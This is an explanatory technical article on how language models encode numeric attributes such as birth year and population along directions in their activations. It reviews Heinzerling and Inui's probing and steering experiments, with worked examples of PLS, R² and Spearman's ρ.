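# Steering numeric attributes along monotone directions in language model activations

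## What does it mean for a model to hold a birth year along a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it learns facts, many of them numeric, such as the year of a person's birth, the population of a town or the elevation of a mountain. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, correctly answers 1902 when asked "In what year was Karl Popper born?". These quantities have a natural order, but they are scattered through the training text in no particular order. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked whether models nevertheless arrange such quantities internally from small to large. They also asked whether shifting the internal state along that arrangement can make the model give a later or earlier year.

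An entity is any person, place or thing with a name. A numeric attribute is a kind of quantity that an entity can have, such as birth year or population. Heinzerling and Inui call this a "numeric property".

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Before the model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names usually span several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the names of places and historical figures through a model called Pythia, and 97% of those names were longer than one token. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model recomputes each token's vector, drawing on the tokens before it, so the vector at the last piece of "Popper" can reflect the whole name. The vector for one token at one layer is called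 an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token, and it generates the answer from these probabilities one token at a time.

In Llama 2 13B, the version with 13 billion parameters, an activation consists of 5,120 numbers. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction is a single vector u in that space. An experimenter can use a direction to measure an activation, by computing how far the activation extends along it, or to move the activation, by adding a multiple αu. The multiple α is the edit weight, and its sign sets which way the activation moves. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions: two of them span a plane, three a three-dimensional space, and so on. (Heinzerling and Inui also use "direction" for a subspace of several dimensions. Here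 it always means one vector.)

Informally, a model holds birth years along a direction if its activations for people with early birth years lie towards one end and those for people with late birth years lie towards the other. This is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it described people encoding numerical samples along an imaginary number line.

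Lee and colleagues also complain that much of the recent literature invokes the hypothesis as a slogan. In their view, such a claim is testable only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and they list Heinzerling and Inui's paper among the many that take linearity as a working assumption. Specified this way, the claim about Popper is fairly modest. It concerns the birth years of well-known people, asked about in English, in Llama 2 13B roughly three tenths of the way up its layers. Evidence for it does not by itself support the same claim about another model or about obscure people.

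### Reading a number and changing it

A direction has two uses, and the first is to read a number from an activation. The experimenter collects activations for many people whose dates are on record, fits a linear regression that predicts the date from the activation, and tests it on people left out of the fit. This regression, called a linear probe, predicts w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a vector of fitted weights and b is a constant. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the death years of 37,539 historical figures and predicted those of held-out figures well. Heinzerling and Inui used a related method, partial least squares, which looks for a few directions along which the activations vary with the number.

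The other is to intervene with a method called steering. While the model works on the question about Popper, the experimenter adds αu to the activations around his name and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from 1902 to 1929, and with a larger α to 1957, the activation had some effect on the answer.

Steering along a direction may not work even if a probe can read the attribute from it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the input leaves a trace that a linear probe can detect) from its use (the model's later computation depends on that trace), and a probe is evidence only of formation. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge the same limit in their own probes. They also warn that if a model only marks which country each place is in, a probe can add up the country markers, weighted by each country's latitude, to produce a map that the model itself does not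 contain. A probe could similarly construct a timeline from markers for centuries.

Barenholtz predicted people's year of death without running a language model, using static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. Averages of these vectors over the words of a name predict it moderately well, and fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries predict it about as well as the activations of Llama 2 7B do. People of one period share a vocabulary, and a regression can use that. So being able to read Popper's birth year from an activation doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

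Reading and steering also differ mathematically. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first equal to a person's date plus their fame and the second equal to their fame alone. The perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing the date while keeping fame fixed alters only the first coordinate, so the displacement that raises the date by one unit is (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights instead would raise the date by two units and lower the fame by one. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point that a probe and a displacement are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation doubles the first entry of the displacement but halves that of the probe, so calling both "the birth-year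 direction" assumes a match that can depend on how the coordinates are scaled.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a finite sample may also pick up factors that happen to occur together with the target in the data. For example, if the later-born people in a sample are more often athletes, the birth-year vector will point partly towards sport.

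### Two scores

The usual score for a reading is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the number to predict, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of all the y. R² is 1 if every prediction is perfect, 0 if the prediction is always the mean, and negative if the predictions are worse than that. If three people were born in 1880, 1900 and 1920 and the predictions are 1885, 1900 and 1915, the squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 800, so R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94.

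R² depends heavily on how widely the numbers spread. When the years span many centuries, a high R² mostly means that the probe finds the right century. Barenholtz obtained an R² of 0.78 for year of death with Llama 2 7B, on data covering nearly 2,800 years. Half of the predictions missed by 95 years or more, and within a single century they hardly put people in the right order.

For steering, the more useful score is Spearman's ρ, which compares two lists by rank order and ignores the size of the steps. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Heinzerling and Inui steered the question about Popper along several candidate directions. Five of the results for one of them, with edit weights scaled to run from −1 to 1, will do as an example:

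| Edit weight α | Stated birth year | Rank of α | Rank of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1902 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 5 | 5 |

When no values tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks in a row and n is the number of rows. Here two rows differ by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Strictly speaking, an effect is monotone if a larger edit weight never lowers the stated number. The example fails this condition at its lower end, where the year drops from 1815 to 1619 as α rises, but it still scores 0.9. If those two years were swapped, ρ would be exactly 1, even though the steps would be uneven, at 196, 87, 30 and 9 years. Ties can lower the score even when the number never falls. Tied values share the average of their ranks, so an answer that stayed at 1902 for four edit weights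 and rose to 1941 at the fifth would score only 0.71. A ρ below 1 can therefore mean either that the number fell at some step or that it stayed the same.

### The formal definitions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used counterfactual pairs to make precise the idea of a concept as a direction. The two cases in a pair differ in one concept and agree in everything else, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a version for yes-or-no concepts. They define Cone(u) as the set {αu : α > 0} of all positive multiples of a vector u, which form a ray from the origin. A concept has a linear representation if there is a single vector u such that, for every counterfactual pair, the vector for the case with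 the concept minus the vector for the case without it lies in Cone(u).

Heinzerling and Inui adapt this to numbers. Let x_i be the activation for entity i and q_i its quantity.

- **Linear representation.** For all pairs i, j with q_i ≠ q_j there exists a steering vector u such that x_i − x_j lies in Cone(u).
- **Monotone representation.** The attribute has a linear representation in Cone(u), and for all triples with q_h > q_i > q_j, where x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, the larger quantity lies further along: α_hj > α_ij.

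The philosophers Bertrand Russell, Karl Popper and Saul Kripke were born in 1872, 1902 and 1940, respectively. Moving along u from Russell's activation should lead first to Popper's and then to Kripke's.

The definitions cannot hold as written, though the picture is clear enough. Kripke and Popper have different birth years, so the condition covers the pair in both orders. If Kripke's activation minus Popper's equals αu with α positive, then Popper's minus Kripke's equals −αu, which is not on the ray. No single u can therefore satisfy the definition once two people have different birth years. A more generous reading allows a new u for each pair, but this makes the definition empty, because any two distinct activations satisfy it when u is their difference.

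Considering only pairs with q_i > q_j fixes this. It is the numeric counterpart of the order Jiang and colleagues use, in which they always subtract the vector without the concept from the vector with it. The condition on triples then becomes redundant. Kripke minus Russell is the sum of Kripke minus Popper and Popper minus Russell, both positive multiples of u, so Kripke must lie further along u than Popper.

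A harder problem remains after the repair. If every such difference is a multiple of one vector, all the activations lie on a single straight line, and people's activations can differ only in their position on it. They could not separately encode Popper's profession or his native city. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation under the linear hypothesis as a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. On that account, the difference between Popper's and Kripke's activations contains a term for the date and many other terms.

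Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from century of death from the activations for historical figures. This reduced the variance by less than 4%, so nearly all of the variation among these people comes from something else. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise found that the first several principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, separated the types of entity in a dataset.

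Jiang and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their pairs differ only in the one concept. For birth years, the matching pair would be Popper, born in 1902, and an otherwise identical Popper born in 1929, but only the first exists. Heinzerling and Inui's practical test amounts to constructing the second. They take Popper's activation x, form x + αu for a range of edit weights α, and check whether the year in the model's output rises and falls with α, scoring the agreement by ρ.

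The test examines how the model responds to the artificial activations. It can't show whether real people's activations are arranged as the definitions require, because the experimenter put the artificial ones on a line in the right order. The test also covers only part of what Heinzerling and Inui had in mind, since they wanted small edits to have small effects and large edits to have large ones, and ρ measures only the order.

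Any candidate direction needs two tests. The first is whether the stated number rises and falls with the edit weight over a useful range. The second is whether the direction is specific to its attribute. An edit that changes Popper's stated birth year from 1902 to 1929 may act on birth years specifically, or it may act on "small" and "large" in general, in which case the same edit should also increase the height the model gives for a mountain.

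## How is the direction for an attribute found?

Heinzerling and Inui used six of the most frequent numeric attributes in Wikidata, a free, volunteer-maintained database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, they drew 1,000 entities at random from the top tenth of a popularity ranking, which combines the number of an entity's connections in Wikidata with the length of its Wikipedia article. The sample includes some odd entries, such as Spock, who dies in 2263, and "Lebanese", which has a population of 8 million.

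Each attribute has one question template. Examples of the resulting questions for different attributes are "In what year was Nina Foch born?", "What is the population of Akhisar?" and "How high is Sondrio?". For each question, the experimenters record the model's activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way up the layers, and the number in the model's answer. For Llama 2 13B, this gives 1,000 activations of 5,120 coordinates each and 1,000 numbers per attribute.

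The regression then predicts the number the model stated, even where it is wrong. If a model puts a town of 25,000 people at 40,000, the target for that town is 40,000. This suits the goal of finding what in the activation goes with the model's answer, but a good fit doesn't show that the model's facts are right. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of regression to study questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", but dropped the entities that the model got wrong. Even with the best of ten wordings, Llama 3 8B gave the correct birth year for only 72% of people and the correct death year for only 67%.

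Heinzerling and Inui chose the token and the layer by trial, on one attribute in one model. They edited the activations of Llama 2 7B at several places while it answered birth-year questions, and looked for the place where the answers followed the edits most closely. At the last token of the name, the rank correlation between edits and answers was 0.99 at both 20% and 40% of the depth, and zero at the top layer. They used the midpoint, 30%, for all attributes and models, though they acknowledge that a fuller search would probably find better places. So the location suits steering birth years in Llama 2 7B, but it may be a poor place to read elevation in another model.

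The activation at the last token of "Popper" can reflect the earlier words "In what year was Karl" but not "born", which comes after it. Any information it holds about Popper's birth year is therefore present before the model has processed the whole question.

### Principal components and partial least squares

The activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the stated numbers form a column y. The mean of each column is subtracted, so every value is a difference from its column's average. The task is to find a vector w such that the entities' positions along it, Xw, help predict y.

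Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the unit vector w along which the positions Xw have the largest variance. It never uses y. Partial least squares (PLS) picks the unit vector for which Xw and y have the largest covariance. The two criteria are related:

cov(Xw, y)² = var(Xw) · var(y) · corr(Xw, y)²

The variance of y is fixed, so PLS favours directions along which the activations both spread widely and correlate with the target.

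Here are three people with only two coordinates each, already centred. The target is the birth year, counted from the average of the three.

| Person | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −10 |
| B | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The squares in the first column sum to 2, those in the second sum to 24, and the products of the two columns sum to 0. The variance is therefore largest along the second coordinate, and the first principal component is (0, 1). This component is useless for predicting the target, since A and C have the same value on it although they are 20 years apart. A regression on it predicts 0 for everybody and has an R² of 0.

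PLS maximises wᵀXᵀy, the dot product of the unit vector w with the fixed vector Xᵀy. This is largest when w points the same way as Xᵀy, so the first PLS vector is Xᵀy scaled to length 1. In the example, Xᵀy has the entries (−1)(−10) + 0 + (1)(10) = 20 and (2)(−10) + 0 + (2)(10) = 0. The first PLS vector is therefore (1, 0). The three people lie at −1, 0 and 1 along it, and multiplying these positions by 10 gives the targets exactly.

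Activations for names resemble this example, since most of their variation has nothing to do with any one number. For bare numerals, however, the first principal component can be enough. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models short prompts in which the model had to repeat a number, and in Llama 2 7B this component alone put the numbers in order with a ρ of 0.97. They also note that PLS distorts the spacing between points because the target shapes the projection, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a model spaces its numbers evenly.

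The formula for the first vector also shows why PLS might supply a direction for steering. Up to a common factor, each entry of Xᵀy is the slope from regressing that coordinate on the target, so the first PLS vector points in the direction the average activation moves as the stated number rises. In the earlier example, the first coordinate is a person's date plus their fame, and the second is fame alone. If four people cover every combination of early (−1) or late (+1) with obscure (−1) or famous (+1), then Xᵀy is (4, 0) and the first PLS vector is (1, 0). Moving along this vector changes the date and leaves fame alone, because date and fame are unrelated among these four people.

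This vector predicts the date only moderately well, with an R² of 0.5, because fame also affects its reading. PLS improves the prediction in rounds. It subtracts what the first component explains from both the activations and the targets, then repeats the same step on the remainder. In the example, the second round yields (0, −1), which cancels the effect of fame and raises R² to 1. After k rounds, PLS has k components, each with its own coefficient. Heinzerling and Inui ran this procedure with up to 50 components, using a standard algorithm called NIPALS from the software library scikit-learn.

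### How well the regressions fit

The table gives the best R² that Heinzerling and Inui obtained for each attribute in four models. The number in brackets is how many components are needed to reach 95% of that value.

| Attribute | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 (4) | 0.90 (6) | 0.89 (3) | 0.75 (2) |
| Death year | 0.84 (4) | 0.82 (4) | 0.80 (3) | 0.61 (2) |
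| Latitude | 0.82 (5) | 0.83 (5) | 0.79 (4) | 0.67 (3) |
| Longitude | 0.79 (6) | 0.83 (5) | 0.78 (5) | 0.74 (5) |
| Population | 0.79 (4) | 0.73 (4) | 0.76 (4) | 0.67 (3) |
| Elevation | 0.43 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.41 (3) | 0.23 (2) |

In every model, birth year has the best fit and elevation the worst. The paper does not explain why elevation fits poorly. The question may be the cause, since many of the places are ordinary towns, and "How high is Demmin?" is an odd thing to ask about a town eight metres above sea level.

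Numbers like these can be misleading, because a linear regression with 5,120 weights and only 1,000 entities can normally match any list of 1,000 numbers perfectly, including one in random order. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a linear probe with 4,096 weights to 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, and R² was 1.0 at every layer of the model. Because the fit couldn't help him choose a layer, he used other checks, such as whether the first principal component of the 26 activations also followed the size of the numbers.

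The scores in the table do not have this defect, because they must come from entities outside the fit. On the data used for fitting, R² can never fall when PLS adds a component, yet the reported R² for birth year in Llama 2 13B peaks at 7 components out of a possible 50. Picking the best of 50 settings does inflate the scores slightly. Heinzerling and Inui also ran two controls. In one they shuffled the stated numbers among the entities, so that Popper might receive Nina Foch's year, and in the other they replaced the activations with random ones. Neither PLS nor PCA found a predictive subspace in either control, so the fits reflect a real connection between the activations and the answers.

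Results are similar in other models, with one exception. El-Shangiti and colleagues obtained an R² above 0.8 with five components for birth year, death year and latitude in Llama 3 8B, and for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took the activations from comparison questions, so the result does not depend on asking for the number directly. AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted PLS models with only one or two components, using activations at the question mark instead of the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, the projections followed the order of birth years with a ρ of 0.84 and the order of populations with a ρ of 0.63. In Llama 3.2 1B, ρ was about the same for populations but only 0.03 for birth years, which means the projections followed practically no order. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of structure among the earlier birth years.

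### Raw or logarithmic populations

The R² for population is hard to interpret without knowing whether the scale is raw or logarithmic, because the populations in the sample range from 0 to 4,915,489,280. Suppose that three towns have 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and a country has 1.3 billion. A regression that cannot tell the towns apart predicts 1 million for each of them and 1.3 billion for the country. On the raw scale, its R² is more than 0.99999, because the errors for the towns are negligible next to the country's population. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step, the same predictions score 0.61.

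Heinzerling and Inui do not state whether they fit raw numbers or logarithms. Their formulas contain the stated quantity and no logarithm, which suggests raw numbers. If so, the 0.79 for Llama 2 13B may mostly reflect a few countries and continents, and the population direction may capture little of the difference between a village and a town. Cacioli states that his probe predicts the logarithm.

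Birth years have a milder version of the problem. The colour scale of the plots runs from −3760 to 2468, with marks at 1832, 1905, 1937 and 1962 in between, so most of the dates appear to be modern and a few remote.

### How many dimensions does an attribute take up?

PLS reached its best fits with 2 to 17 components, but 2 to 6 are enough for 95% of the best fit, and 2 or 3 for 80%. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the models encode nearly all of the information about an attribute in subspaces of 2 to 6 dimensions. They compare this with Gurnee and Tegmark's PCA subspaces, which had 50 to 100 dimensions.

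This supports the claim that the information is easy to extract, but the number of components is weaker evidence of how the model stores a year. A PLS regression with k components predicts y from XWc, where the columns of W are the k vectors and c holds their coefficients. Wc is a single vector, and the positions of the entities along it give exactly the same predictions. One direction is therefore always as good as the whole subspace for reading one number. PLS uses the extra components to find that direction, and some of them may only cancel the effect of irrelevant attributes, as the second component did with fame in the example with four people.

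The number of components matters more for steering, where the experimenter pushes along one component at a time. In Llama 2 13B, the first birth-year component alone reaches an R² of roughly 0.5, which is between 50% and 60% of the best R². For latitude and longitude, the first component reaches less than half of the best R². Pushing along any one component therefore changes only part of what the regression uses.

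Heinzerling and Inui raise a different doubt, which concerns the intrinsic dimension of the activations, meaning the number of independent ways in which they vary. This number may be far smaller than the thousands of coordinates in each activation, and estimates for other language models range from about 10 to 70. In Llama 2 7B, the best fit for latitude uses 10 components. If that model's intrinsic dimension were also 10, those components would capture all the variation in its activations, so finding latitude among them would be unsurprising.

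### What a good fit leaves open

A direction can depend on the wording of the prompts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of Mistral 7B to predict the logarithms of written numbers. R² exceeded 0.998 on artificial questions that all followed one pattern, but was 0.51 when they trained and tested a probe on numbers in scientific papers. Within the artificial questions, a probe trained on ordinary decimals scored only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the near-perfect score to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. Heinzerling and Inui's regressions use one question per attribute, so their fits do not show whether the birth-year direction would also work for a question like "How old would Karl Popper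 be today?".

The control shows little about what the regression picks up, because its random activations carry no information about Popper and are easy to beat. Static word vectors are a much harder comparison. Barenholtz tested them on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected, with the true coordinates and dates as targets. Using three published sets of word vectors, and averaging the vectors of the words in each name, he obtained an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The activations of Llama 2 7B gave 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

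Averaging cannot distinguish between people with the same name, such as John Smith. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to that article and the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the entities that have such a vector. GloVe is one of the three sets of word vectors.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
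|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama 2 7B is clearly more precise than the fixed article vectors for places, but not for dates. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because each one is already matched to the right person or place, whereas a language model has to identify the person or place from the name. The article vectors also derive from Wikipedia, the source of the test data.

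Much of what the regressions recover is the country a place belongs to or the century a person belongs to. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any language model in the comparison. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country or century could linearly predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what remained of Llama 2 7B's activations could still order places within a country moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For people within a century, the correlation was 0.13.

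He also divided the historical figures into five blocks by year of death, fitted the probe on four and predicted the fifth. If activations for later people lie further along a single line throughout history, a probe fitted on four blocks should also work on the one left out. For Llama 2 7B, R² was 0.19, which is weak support for a single timeline, although the test is hard because predicting the first and last blocks requires extrapolation. The static vectors scored below zero.

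Barenholtz's results do not transfer directly to the birth-year direction in Llama 2 13B, because Heinzerling and Inui used popular entities, put the names inside questions and predicted the model's own answers. They also did not try static vectors, so it is unknown how much of their 0.91 score could come from word associations alone.

The quality of the fit also does not reliably predict how well steering works. Elevation has by far the lowest R² in Llama 2 13B, but steering along its direction changes the stated elevations in the expected order slightly more consistently than steering along the birth-year direction changes the stated birth years.

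## What happens to the answer when activations are pushed along the direction?

While the model processes the question, Heinzerling and Inui add αu to its activations, where u is one of the vectors that PLS found for the attribute. Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues used a similar method on neural networks that solve arithmetic problems, in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers* (2022).

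The edit weights span the range of real activations along u. For each vector, the experimenters take the lowest and highest positions among the 1,000 entities used in the fit and go from one to the other in 80 steps. They ask about 100 new entities at every step, which yields 8,000 answers per vector. In the examples below, the weights are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no edit. Every question ends with "One word answer only" so that the model replies with a bare number.

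This range limits the size of the push but not where the activation ends up. Suppose the activations for real people lie between −25 and 25 along u. The largest push would move an activation at 20 to 45, far beyond that of any real person. The most extreme answers may therefore come from activations that no name would produce.

A single edit is often too weak, because later layers can partly undo a change to an earlier one (self-repair). Heinzerling and Inui therefore edit five neighbouring layers, centred 30% of the way up the model. In each layer they edit the last token of the name, up to two tokens before it and one after it. In the question about Popper, the token after the name is "born". PLS found u at one token in one layer, but Heinzerling and Inui add it to as many as 20 activations, and it may not mean the same thing in all of them. The pushes may also add up, because each layer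 in these models adds its result to the activation it receives, which carries a push at one layer over to the next. Five pushes could move the last activation by as much as 5αu, so it is safest to treat α as a relative measure.

In the birth-year search on Llama 2 7B that led to this site, editing the activation at the token after the name worked as well as editing it at the name, with a correlation of 0.99 at 40% of the depth. Editing at the question mark gave a correlation of 0.97 at the bottom of the model and zero at 80% of the depth. Edits at the top layer cannot work, because a token's activation affects later tokens only through the layers above it.

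In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested a different kind of edit to birth years across layers of the same model. It worked best at layer 8 of 32, which agrees with the earlier search. The best layer may differ for other tasks. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in calendar and clock arithmetic, edits to the input value had larger effects in earlier layers, while edits to the result had larger effects in later ones.

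### Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui published the answers that Llama 2 13B gave for Popper at 21 edit weights along each of the first six PLS components. The table shows about half of the weights for three of the components. The ρ values in the last row use all 21 weights.

| Edit weight α | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
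| −0.6 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| **ρ** | **0.91** | **0.87** | **0.98** |

Component 5 has the cleanest effect: the year never falls as α rises, and ρ is below 1 only because neighbouring weights often give the same year. The effect is larger upwards than downwards. The first small downward push, at −0.1, lowers the year by 20, and the other nine together lower it by only two more. Upward pushes raise the year by as much as 110, to 2012, although the man whose birth year the model is giving died in 1994.

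Surprisingly, component 5 is the best of the six for changing the model's answer about Popper's birth year, even though it adds almost nothing to the prediction of birth years. PLS extracts components in order of covariance with the target, and the first four achieve 95% of the best fit in this model. But this result is for one person, and the best of six candidates will look good partly by luck.

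Along component 1, a larger downward push does not reliably give an earlier year. As the push grows, the year moves from 1902 to 1883, drops to 1619 for four weights in a row, returns to 1888 and then falls to 1815. Across all weights, ρ is still 0.91, mostly because every downward push gives a year before 1902 and no upward push does. Among the ten negative weights alone, ρ is 0.20.

None of the ten downward pushes along component 2 has any effect, so the component can make Popper younger in the model's answer but not older. Its effect is still monotone, because it never reverses direction. Component 1 has a higher score even though its effect sometimes does reverse.

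ρ can also be high when the edit gives only coarse control over the answer. If the model answers 1902 for the lower 40 of 80 edit weights and 1941 for the upper 40, ρ is 0.87 even though the model gives only two different answers.

### The population of Zittau

Zittau is a German town of about 25,000 people. With unedited activations, Llama 2 13B outputs a population of 40,000. Pushing the activations along the first population component changes the answer as follows.

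| Edit weight α | Stated population |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.7 | 12,000 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 20,000 |
| −0.3 and −0.2 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 and 0 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 million |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 7.5 billion |

The population in the answer never falls as α increases, but some values are tied, so ρ is 0.98 rather than 1, the same score as for Popper along component 5. All the downward pushes together reduce the population to a bit less than a third, while the first upward push alone multiplies it by 250. From α = 0.5 onwards, the model gives the town as many inhabitants as the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui note that the largest values are more plausible for a planet than for a municipality. They suspect that common figures in the training text, such as the populations of China and the world, contribute to the jumps.

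The Zittau example supports the claim that this direction is related to "more people" and "fewer people", but it does not show that anyone could use the direction to set the population to a chosen value. Except for 10 million at a single weight, the model's answers are either plausible for a small town or above a billion.

### Averages over 100 entities

Heinzerling and Inui also computed ρ separately for each of the 100 new entities and averaged the results. They added three attributes: the year a person began working ("work period start"), the year something was founded ("inception") and area. They published no R² for these three attributes.

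| Attribute | R², Llama 2 13B | Mean ρ, Llama 2 13B | R², Llama 2 7B | Mean ρ, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work period start | – | 0.90 | – | 0.81 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Inception | – | 0.70 | – | 0.53 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
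| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Area | – | 0.54 | – | 0.49 |

All the averages are positive, so the answers tend to rise with the edit weight for every attribute. The nine values for Llama 2 13B in Heinzerling and Inui's heat map have a mean of 0.74, but they report 0.85 in the text. They also do not state which component the averages are for, which could matter a lot because ρ for Popper ranges from 0.39 to 0.98 over the first six components.

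The low scores for longitude and population may mean that the model represents these attributes less well, as Heinzerling and Inui conclude, but the scores have other explanations. If the population in the answer stays the same for most weights and then jumps, the ties alone would lower ρ. Longitude wraps around from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west, so no straight line can keep all places in order. Many of the answers were also not valid longitudes. Two longitudes can differ by at most 360 degrees, but the scale on the plot of average changes in Llama 2 13B extends to 14,000.

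The plots also show the size of the effects, which ρ does not measure. In Llama 2 13B, the band of one standard deviation around the average change in birth year reaches roughly 150 years above zero but less than 25 years below it, so Popper's lopsided response seems to be typical. In Mistral 7B, the same band for latitude stays within six degrees of zero, about the distance from Rome to Munich.

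The same α can turn two entities' activations by different angles and lengthen them by different proportions. Suppose u has length 1 and two activations are perpendicular to it, one of length 10 and the other of length 40. Adding 10u turns the first by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%, but it turns the second by only 14 degrees and lengthens it by 3%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) argues that this makes a single coefficient hard to interpret. It found that seven language models represented the tested concepts mainly in an activation's direction and hardly at all in its length. Averaging ρ over entities, rather than the changes in years or metres, avoids part of this problem because each ρ compares an entity only with itself.

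### Why the best-read attribute need not be the best-steered

Among the six attributes with an R², elevation fits poorly but steers best in Llama 2 13B and second best in Llama 2 7B. Population and longitude fit much better but steer worse. In the 13B model, elevation is the only mismatch, because the other five attributes rank in the same order on R² and ρ, apart from the tie between population and longitude. In the 7B model, longitude is also a large mismatch, with the second-highest R² (tied with latitude) and the lowest ρ of the six.

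The mismatch between R² and the effect of a push remains when R² is computed from one component instead of several, to match the single component each push uses. The first component alone reaches an R² of about 0.5 for population in Llama 2 13B and less than 0.26 for elevation.

Part of the explanation is that other differences between entities make an attribute harder to read along a direction but don't interfere with steering. In the earlier example with date and fame, differences in fame blurred the reading along the first PLS vector. Steering avoids this problem because it holds the person fixed, so fame stays constant. The same could be true of the elevation direction u. Many other things about a town may affect its position along u, but pushing the town's activations along u would still raise the stated height.

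A regression can also predict the number accurately from a direction that steers badly. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the model's next-token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv is close to zero, a small push along v has little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) analyses steering in this way and splits the effect of a push into the three factors in its title. R² does not depend on J, only on how the activations vary with the number.

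Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues produced both cases with birth years. They used Heinzerling and Inui's data and Llama 2 7B, but gave the model the text "[name] was born in 19" and looked at the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected decade. To test a direction v, they took the activation for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its position along v with that of a person born in the 1980s. If the model uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from 2 towards 8. Because the new position along v comes from a real person, this swap largely avoids the problem of extreme pushes.

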